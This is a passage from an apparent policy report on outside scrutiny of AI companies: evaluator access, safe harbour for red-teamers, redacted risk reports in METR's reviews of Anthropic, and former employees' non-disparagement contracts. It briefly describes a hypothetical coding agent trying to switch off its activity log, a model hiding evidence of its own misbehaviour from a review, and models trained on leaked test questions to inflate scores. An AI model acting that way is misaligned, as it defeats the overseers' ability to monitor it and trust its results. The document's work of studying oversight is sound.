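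Some of the dangers of giving outside evaluators access are serious. An evaluator's employee could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and anyone who stole the weights would have the whole product. Attackers might also find it easier to steal an evaluator's password than to break into the company. Even an honest evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, sort these dangers into seven categories and match them with controls, such as accounts that expire and access limited to what a test requires.

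Companies can often let evaluators use grey-box methods through an online connection, so that the weights never leave the company's computers. They can keep the most sensitive documents in a room on site and record who reads them. This takes staff time, which a company may not have in the weeks before a release. Most of these dangers are reasons to control how evaluators get access, but few explain a short test, because an evaluator who has already spent five days with a model learns few new trade secrets in another fifteen.

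Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions and scoring methods secret from AI companies. When they test a model through a company's servers, the company can record the questions. If those questions end up in the training data, the next model may score well because it has seen the answers. Bucknall and colleagues give this as the reason why OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on a "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning test, and not on the version its creators keep fully hidden. Even without the questions, a company that knows how an evaluator scores answers can train its model to suit the scoring method.

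SecureBio keeps some of its questions from everyone outside the organisation. If a model gets 80% on the questions that companies have seen and 55% on equally difficult hidden ones, the gap suggests that the model has learned the test. SecureBio also reports only overall scores, so that a developer can't work on particular questions.

When testers keep their questions secret, a company can't check for badly written ones, so it has a harder time challenging a result it thinks is wrong. The method in AVERI's pilot with Google protects both sides' secrets, but the company still has to trust that the questions are good.

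Confidentiality terms also determine who describes the results. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that it had the final say on which material from evaluators went into its system cards, and that it showed evaluators any summary of their work before publishing it. OpenAI's control over the system card matters less if the evaluator can also publish its own report, as SecureBio did for GPT-5.5.

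### Researchers nobody invited

Most outside researchers have no special agreement with the company, so they open an ordinary account and accept the terms of service. To test a chatbot's safeguards, they have to try to get round them, which the terms forbid. The company's software can't easily distinguish a researcher doing this from a criminal, so it may close her account. If she opens another one to finish the study, she breaks the terms again, and the company has a stronger case if it decides to sue.

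Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a review of seven leading developers' policies, which found that none offered comprehensive protection for independent research. The policies didn't allow researchers to bypass the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to look for threats to national security. Some companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws. Many of the leading companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Some paid for reports of security flaws, but few protected people who studied whether the models were safe.

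"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that AI companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who test their systems in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates supported the idea in an open letter in March 2024. Researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software already had similar protection through company promises, established rules for reporting flaws and US Justice Department policy.

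Companies may have changed their policies since the review, but Brundage and colleagues were still asking for safe harbours in January 2026, which suggests that the problem remained. They want to protect only people who follow established good practice, and not to excuse anyone who causes real harm. A criminal could still claim to be a researcher after the company catches him. A company could reduce that risk by asking researchers to register projects beforehand, or by protecting only those who report flaws promptly and privately. Registration would give the company early warning of a study that could embarrass it, so it would be better for an independent body to keep the register.

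Terms of service also limit what researchers can learn without a company's invitation. A researcher with an ordinary account can test the public product but not an unreleased model, so even complete legal protection would not have let her see the agents in METR's pilot.

### Subpoenas to critics

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to several nonprofits that had criticised it. They included Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the company from restructuring as a more conventional business.

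Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to his home. It asked for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and that the company wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether OpenAI's critics were coordinating with Musk. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

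Kwon's reason could justify a request for Encode's financial records and any correspondence with Musk. It is a poor explanation for why, as Calvin described, Encode was also asked for documents about SB 53, a California AI safety bill it had supported. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on "mission alignment", wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

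OpenAI doesn't dispute that it sent the subpoenas, but the claim that it meant to intimidate its critics is an allegation. The subpoenas didn't stop anyone from testing a model, so their effect on evidence of risk is indirect. A small nonprofit that receives one has to spend money on lawyers, and a former employee may decide not to tell the nonprofit about a danger if OpenAI could obtain the messages.

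### Auditing, evaluators' own rules and the EU Code

Brundage and colleagues want audits of whole companies, including how they use unreleased models, protect them from theft and make decisions about safety. Auditors would read internal records and interview staff. The proposal grades audits by how much confidence readers should have in them, from AAL-1, roughly the best of current practice, to AAL-4, at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to aim for AAL-2 soon, which would give auditors more private information and make them less reliant on the companies' own statements. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

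A new body, modelled on the one that inspects the firms that audit US public companies, would oversee the auditors. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, so companies would gain less by choosing a lenient one. Staff of AVERI, METR and Apollo helped write the proposal. They know auditing well but would also benefit if companies had to buy more of it. The proposal also suggests that governments buy AI only from companies that accept audits, which would encourage companies to accept them without forcing them to.

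Evaluators can also refuse bad terms. SecureBio follows the AEF-1 standard, which it wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Under this standard, the evaluator chooses the methods, says publicly if its access was too limited, and doesn't let companies remove unfavourable results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that findings must affect a company's decisions. However, a company can avoid such rules if even one evaluator is willing to work without them.

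The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice puts more outside pressure on companies, because it explains how they can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to giving independent evaluators enough access, information, time and resources. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, about four times what Apollo had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For monitoring after release, it calls for access to the versions of a model with the fewest safety measures and to the reasoning those versions produce.

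The Code requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues think that AL1 is the minimum the Code requires, that AL2 matches its phrase "the state of the art", and that AL3 goes beyond that, though they admit that others could read it differently. A company could argue that black-box access is enough because its model poses little risk, but an evaluator might need deeper access to check whether the risk is low. The European Commission could settle much of this by making AL2 the normal requirement for the most capable models. It would also need to require access to records of how a company uses its models internally, which the three levels don't cover.

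## Editing risk reports before they are published

Suppose a company's engineers write in a draft risk report: "In a million tasks a week, our coding agent tries to switch off its activity log about 200 times. We do not know why." Executives, lawyers and the communications team read the draft. A month later, the company publishes a report that contains only true sentences but gives readers no hint of the problem.

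### How a draft can change

Any of these changes could produce that result:

| Change | What the public might read | What would expose the change |
|---|---|---|
| Softer wording | "The agent occasionally took actions that affected logging." | The earlier draft |
| Omission | Nothing | The agent's records, or an engineer who has read them |
| A convenient threshold | "Attempts stayed below our alert level of 1 in 1,000 tasks." | The date on which the company set the level |
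| A convenient closing date | "We knew of no such attempts on 15 July." | The date of the discovery, 16 July |
| Redaction | A blacked-out paragraph | The full text |
| Revision after review | A paragraph without the claim that a reviewer criticised | The version that the reviewer first read |

An alert level of 1 in 1,000 is informative if the company chose it before anyone counted the attempts, but not if the company chose it after learning that the rate was 1 in 5,000. Closing dates are harder to criticise, because every report needs one and a long report takes weeks to write. But readers don't know what the company learned in those weeks.

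Revision after review usually improves a report, but a company can also respond to criticism of a weak argument by deleting the evidence that showed the weakness. Someone who has only the final version can't tell which happened.

### Redaction rights and editorial control

Editorial control is broader than a right to redact, because it would let a company reword the conclusions, choose which findings appear or stop publication.

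METR's agreements with Anthropic give the company only the right to require redactions. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace and company equipment in its offices but kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Clubic, 2026). The companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report also had "no editorial control", as quoted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

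A company could still slant a report by using a right to redact it. Suppose an evaluator has ten findings about a model, seven alarming and three reassuring, and concludes that the danger is growing. The company removes six of the alarming findings as trade secrets and leaves the reassuring ones in. The evaluator wrote every remaining sentence, but readers see an alarming conclusion with one finding for it and three against, and many would decide that the evaluator had exaggerated.

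How much evidence a company can edit out of a report depends on what its contract with the evaluator lets it remove. A right to remove "non-public information" covers almost everything an evaluator learns inside the company. A narrower right might cover only training methods, security details and personal data, and would leave the evaluator free to report that a test had gone badly.

Some redactions are minor. METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, and a staff member, Lucas Sato, later listed what METR had removed: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said none of this affected METR's conclusions. Readers can't check this, but they know what kind of material is missing.

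### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports, 2025–2026

Before METR worked inside Anthropic, it reviewed risk reports Anthropic had written. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning actions by the models themselves that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public.

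METR thought this was much closer to the kind of outside scrutiny it hoped to see, but warned that its practices would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review. Both drafts came from Anthropic. A dishonest developer would leave a damaging result out of the unredacted draft as well, so comparing the two would not reveal the omission.

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) noted that its copy included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions, with an appendix on how the reviews differed. METR thought that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly.

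METR was more critical in May. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR considered the survey weak evidence because few people had answered it, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

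Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". That mistake matters less than the survey's small size. If 20 people answer a question and none says yes, the true share of yeses could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 19 answers, the limit rises to 15%. Either figure calls for caution, but a reader told only that "nobody said yes" might not realize this.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It had tested the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any important field. But readers who had only Anthropic's report would have had little reason to accept that conclusion. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that reflected the changes Anthropic was expected to make, and recommended reading the original.

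METR also pointed out that Anthropic had considered the danger of fully automated research but had missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. That possibility became the main question in Anthropic's next report.

The May review also shows how a report can omit evidence without any redactions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions. But Anthropic's argument relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the staff survey, which it summarised but did not publish. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

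### Whether AI had doubled the speed of research

Anthropic published its second full risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. The 186-page report contained some bad news. For eleven months, until April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons had not run on 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

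In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Anthropic's report included the failure of the filters, which an editor determined to make the company look good would surely have cut.

The passage on AI research was less candid. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

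The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out how uncertain that estimate was. Suppose Anthropic thought there was a 40% chance that the true factor was above two. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would then be more likely right than wrong, but readers couldn't tell whether the company put that chance at 40% or 2%.

METR also calculated the speed-up from the private figures and got 1.97 for one leading indicator. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, since nobody could measure a speed-up accurately enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The choice of limit matters because "less than 2" sounds reassuring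 and "at least 1.5" doesn't, even though both can describe a speed-up of 1.9.

The exact factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. The threshold is meant to give the company time to prepare, so it can be crossed while the danger is still small. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

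In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold seemed to have "already been crossed", after reading METR's findings and Anthropic's policy. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

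Nobody has shown that an editor at Anthropic softened the public sentence on purpose. People who shorten a long technical passage often drop the uncertainty first. Anthropic also let METR see the private version and did not use its right to redact the private wording from METR's review. Without that review, the public would have had only the more reassuring sentence.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

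METR read the private report as part of a larger assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over those eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

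METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that donations fund METR. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

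The central measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score. METR estimated that the scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR could see this partly because it had scores for models that Anthropic had not released. It dated each model from the day it became available to most employees, which put private and public models on the same timeline. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at the public models could have argued that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Including the internal models helped raise the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

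The interval understates how uncertain the figure is, because it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

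A company writing its own report could have chosen any of these figures. If Anthropic had wanted to seem slow, it could have published only the 1.1 figure, described the method accurately, and truthfully said that it fitted the data. This would be harder to detect than a redaction, because nothing would be missing. METR avoided the problem by reporting the whole range.

METR also used evidence other than benchmarks. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about AI's share.

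This estimate doesn't directly test the sentence in the August report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explains that in August Anthropic compared its research with what it could do without AI, while METR compared Anthropic's progress with its own past. If the rate is now 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the rate without that help would be about 1.2, so the help would have multiplied progress by about 1.6. That leaves out whatever AI was already contributing before October 2025. The full effect of AI should therefore be larger, but METR's headline figure can't show whether it was above or below two.

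### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens with a redaction statement. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

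The main items on each side were:

| Published | Withheld |
|---|---|
| The trend in benchmark scores, including internal models | Key intermediate measures |
| METR's overall estimate and its range | Estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better training methods have become) |
| The rough share of the acceleration due to AI | Details of what might slow further progress |
| Some of what staff said in interviews and informal polls | Details of forecasts |

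Some of the weakest evidence was published. In emoji polls on Slack, staff said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days might still have to wait a week for the result. Readers can see the poll results but not the estimates of algorithmic progress, which are probably much more direct evidence of how fast the models are improving.

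Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. According to Brinsa, METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

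This reason is stronger for some items than for others. A rival that learned what was slowing Anthropic down, and how Anthropic planned to fix it, might save months of work. If faster AI development is dangerous, keeping this information from rivals also makes people safer. A single number for algorithmic progress would reveal much less, because it measures how fast the methods improved without describing them, but a rival might use separate numbers for each stage of training to decide where to concentrate its effort. Outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic's choices about what to withhold were sensible, since they can't see what it withheld.

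There are reasons to doubt that Anthropic was hiding a worse danger. It allowed METR to publish the conclusion that most people would find alarming, and its chief executive had already called for a slowdown in September. But it was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast, while details of a bottleneck might please them less. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the full evidence for acceleration is stronger than the published part. However, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

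Anthropic also dropped one of METR's planned checks midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have examined how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic may have had an ordinary reason, such as a shortage of staff to prepare the data. But a redaction statement that covered only deleted passages would not have included this change, because there was no passage to delete. Readers know about it because METR reported it separately.

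### Anthropic's refusal to give Parliament the full report

On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the complete METR safety report. He gave the company a week to hand it over or explain the cuts, in Faisal's words, "redaction by redaction" (*UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, 2026).

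On 4 December, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White (2026) wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote, describing this as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. White also called the findings serious and said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

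Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. The committee had to judge the risks facing the country, he wrote, and needed evidence to do so. He also said that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety". He set a new deadline of 11 December.

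Byrne has the better argument on the most important point. White's reason explains why Anthropic doesn't want rivals to read the report, but it doesn't apply to a parliamentary committee. White also gave a single reason for all the redactions, although METR had described the missing evidence by category. Anthropic could have done the same and said why each category was sensitive.

White could have made a stronger case by writing about leaks. A committee has several members and a staff, and few of them will have handled secrets worth billions of dollars to a competitor. Members of Parliament can't be sued for what they say in parliamentary proceedings, so Anthropic would have little protection if one of them read out a figure. The committee might also struggle to interpret an estimate of algorithmic progress without expert help.

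Specialists at the UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic, could read the full report and answer the committee's questions about it. Members could ask whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions, and whether any of it suggests a danger that METR did not mention. They would then have a second opinion without seeing the figures themselves. This would work only if the institute were free to disagree with Anthropic in public.

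Because Anthropic is based in San Francisco, an American subpoena would put more pressure on it. Mowshowitz has backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company to see the full report. He also wrote that he would accept the redactions if there would be no report without them. Those positions are compatible, but a company that expects a subpoena after every voluntary assessment may allow fewer assessments.

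### Redaction statements

METR's agreement with Anthropic gave METR the right to include a redaction statement. Without that right, an evaluator might have to publish a redacted report as if it were complete.

The statements vary a good deal. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR said there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions", except where it noted otherwise. A reader can treat that report as nearly complete. In the November assessment, METR warned that most of the best evidence was missing, so a reader should treat the conclusion more like the opinion of a well-informed witness.

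A statement would be more useful if it also said whether the missing evidence made the danger look larger or smaller. In the earlier example, the evaluator could write that six of the seven alarming findings were missing and all the reassuring ones remained. This would reveal no trade secret and stop a company from making a report look weaker by cutting selectively. Such a statement would have been harder to write in November, when METR was unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, but it would still have been worth saying "We could not agree which way it points" for each item.

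A redaction statement cannot cover evidence that the evaluator never saw. It also helps little when a company summarises a private survey in its own report, as Anthropic did in February. The equivalent for a company's own report would be a list of the internal tests and surveys used in it, noting which ones the public can read.

### Publishing both versions of a review

Because METR published its original review in May as well as the updated one, readers could learn that Anthropic's first argument had been inadequate. If METR had published only the updated review, the record would have shown the company's better report but not its weak first attempt. Knowing about that attempt helps readers decide how much to trust the next report.

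A company that knows its mistakes will become public may show reviewers a more polished draft, or show them the draft later, when it is harder to change. An evaluator could reduce this problem by letting companies correct simple errors privately, while publishing the first version of any criticism that affected a conclusion. The miscounted survey answer would probably count as a simple error, and the complaint about the survey as a whole as a criticism that affected a conclusion.

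The speed of a review matters too. METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, 16 weeks after the closing date of 15 July. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made about as much progress in those 16 weeks as it would once have made in seven months. By the time readers learned whether the models in the report had crossed a threshold, those models were no longer the company's best.

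### A trusted reader of the full text

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. This worked for the factor of two, where METR read both versions and reported the difference.

The arrangement relies heavily on one reader. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Disclosure was the right response, but the offer illustrates that evaluators and AI companies recruit from the same small group of people. With a second reader, chosen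 by a government or another evaluator, it would matter less if one person had a reason to be lenient.

A trusted evaluator who reads the private version also needs a way to find what the company left out of it. Suppose a company has logged 200 incidents with its agents and describes the ten worst in its report. The evaluator could pick 20 of the other 190 at random and check whether any is as serious as those ten. If 19 of those 190 are that serious, the sample has about an 89% chance of including at least one of them. The company can't prepare by editing a few files, because it doesn't know which ones the evaluator will pick. It could still keep an incident out of the log, and the evaluator might discover that only by interviewing staff whom the company hadn't selected.

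A company could give an AI model such as Claude the published report, the private version and thousands of internal messages, and ask it to list every omission that might change a reader's mind. The model could repeat the check for each draft, which no human reviewer would have time to do. It would have had a good chance of catching the change from "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor" to "not yet".

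But the company would choose the documents, write the instructions and decide what to do with the list. A model that was hiding its own bad behaviour could also leave the evidence off the list. An evaluator could partly address these problems by running the check itself, using a different developer's model, and publishing the instructions and the number of omissions the company declined to fix.

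## Contracts that silence former employees, and the laws that limit them

A former employee of an AI company may know what its risk report leaves out. The company can no longer fire her for telling people, but it can still hold her to a contract. She will almost certainly have signed a non-disclosure agreement when she joined, and the company may also have asked her to accept a non-disparagement clause, either then or when she left.

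### What a non-disparagement clause adds

Suppose the company publishes a risk report on its website. The former researcher reads it, thinks one of the tests is too easy to show anything, and wants to say so in a newspaper. The test is public and the opinion is her own, so the non-disclosure agreement doesn't stop her. Defamation law doesn't either, because in general it covers only false statements of fact. But a non-disparagement clause prohibits the criticism even if she is right.

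Such a clause can last for life and can itself be secret. OpenAI's standard exit agreement had both features until 2024. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an essay that reproduces parts of the agreement, departing employees promised not to make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements about the company that were likely to damage its good name, and to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Kelsey Piper, who revealed the agreement in Vox in May 2024, as writing that merely acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it.

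Secrecy makes the clause more effective because outsiders who don't know about it misinterpret silence. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 former researchers think it is careless, and 20 of those 30 would normally say so in public. The company gets all 100 to sign, and only one speaks. A reader who doesn't know about the contracts will infer that probably only one or two researchers were worried and nearly everyone left happy, while a reader who knows about them will learn almost nothing from the silence of the other 99.

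The essay estimated that more than 500 people might have signed OpenAI's agreement. Only five had publicly reported being released from it. The essay invited anyone free to speak to say so, which would make the others' silence more noticeable. Some of the people on its list worked for evaluators and government AI institutes, where a duty not to criticise OpenAI would be especially awkward. Several of these people replied that they had never signed, so 500 may be too high.

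A former OpenAI employee who had moved to METR, the evaluator, replied that ordinary confidentiality was a bigger obstacle than the non-disparagement clause. Confidentiality already covers any criticism based on what someone saw inside a company, so the clause matters only for criticism based on public information. The same person also mentioned informal pressure, because a company can become less willing to work with a critic or make life harder for the critic's former colleagues. Removing the clause therefore lets former employees say only a little more. But they could then explain what is wrong with a published test, which is useful because most readers can't work it out for themselves.

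### Shares, damages and arbitration

The shares that AI companies give their staff usually "vest" over several years. Employees usually regard vested shares as theirs, like salary already in their bank account, but a company can threaten to cancel them if its contracts give it the power.

A company can also let a critic keep her shares but stop her from selling them. Shares in a private company don't trade on a stock exchange, so staff usually wait for the company to arrange a sale. If she is excluded from every sale, she gets no cash from her shares, however much they are worth on paper. This threat would be much weaker once the company's shares traded publicly.

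Damages could be worse, because OpenAI's agreement made anyone who broke it liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur". Investors valued the company at about $80 billion at the time, so a critical article that lowered its value by 0.1% would have cost it $80 million. OpenAI would have had to prove that the article caused the loss, which would be difficult, but the author would have had to pay lawyers in the meantime.

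A company may not need to go to court to silence a former employee. Many employment contracts require disputes to go to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides them, usually in private. The arbitrator can order the former employee to stop talking long before deciding who is right.

A clause can deter people even if the company never uses it. Suppose a former researcher holds $2 million in vested shares and thinks there is a 5% chance that the company would cancel them if she criticised it. Speaking would cost her $100,000 on average, with no financial gain. If the company said it had never cancelled anyone's shares, she might lower her estimate to 1%, but the average cost would still be $20,000. Some people don't think this way. The former employee at METR couldn't recall financial penalties ever affecting a decision, and had assumed the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism.

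### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement terms since at least 2017, and its contracts had put their shares at risk since 2019. A standard letter gave them 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their vested shares. In two cases Vox examined, the documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one former employee refused to sign and took legal advice, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his shares and instead said it could prevent him from selling them.

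Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, also refused. Sayidali and colleagues put the shares he risked at nearly $2 million. The shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth, according to a collection of cases by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). He kept the right to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still barred him from revealing its secrets.

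The day after Piper's first article, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and wouldn't. He apologised for the provision and said, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' shares. His signature doesn't prove that he had read or remembered the clause. But Jason Kwon, who had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline, told staff that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, so someone senior knew about it before the press did.

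Altman's statement that OpenAI never took anyone's shares may well be true, but it is a weak defence. According to Vox, most former employees gave in to the pressure, so OpenAI had no reason to carry out its threat against them.

On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested shares, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release people from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", NBC Los Angeles reported. In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Senior people are more likely to negotiate such a clause and to know something important. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described those released as "a majority" of past employees.

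OpenAI said in some of the release emails that it was releasing the recipient from the clause, and in others that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Unlike a release, which is meant to be permanent, a company's intentions can change, especially under new management. Even the releases may have been flawed, because under the original agreement, only a document signed by both sides could change its terms. If OpenAI had later sued a former employee who relied on such an email, a court might well have sided with her, but she would have needed a lawyer to fight the case.

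The email that released one former employee from the duty not to criticise OpenAI apparently didn't end the duty to keep the agreement secret, so the former employee couldn't safely tell anyone about the release. They asked OpenAI for permission and got it, but others who were released may have stayed quiet.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

The dispute soon turned to whether OpenAI's contracts also discouraged people from going to the government. On 1 July 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about a formal complaint they had filed. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that they asked the agency to enforce its rules against contracts that discourage people from raising concerns with regulators.

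The letter said that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses contained no exemption for disclosures to the SEC, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*. The agreements also appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI insisted it had never tried to prevent such disclosures. Even if OpenAI meant to allow them, an employee couldn't know that from a contract with no exemption.

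Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint in a letter to Altman, writing that the agreements might be "stifling your employees from making protected disclosures to government regulators" (Grassley, 2024). The whistleblowers' claim that OpenAI broke the law is an allegation, but the text of the exit agreements is public, so outsiders can judge much of the claim themselves.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

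Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They argued that companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to share it with governments, and none to share it with the public. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they focus on illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

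The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or punish it by interfering with vested financial benefits
2. to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
3. to support open criticism, including in public, as long as people protect trade secrets
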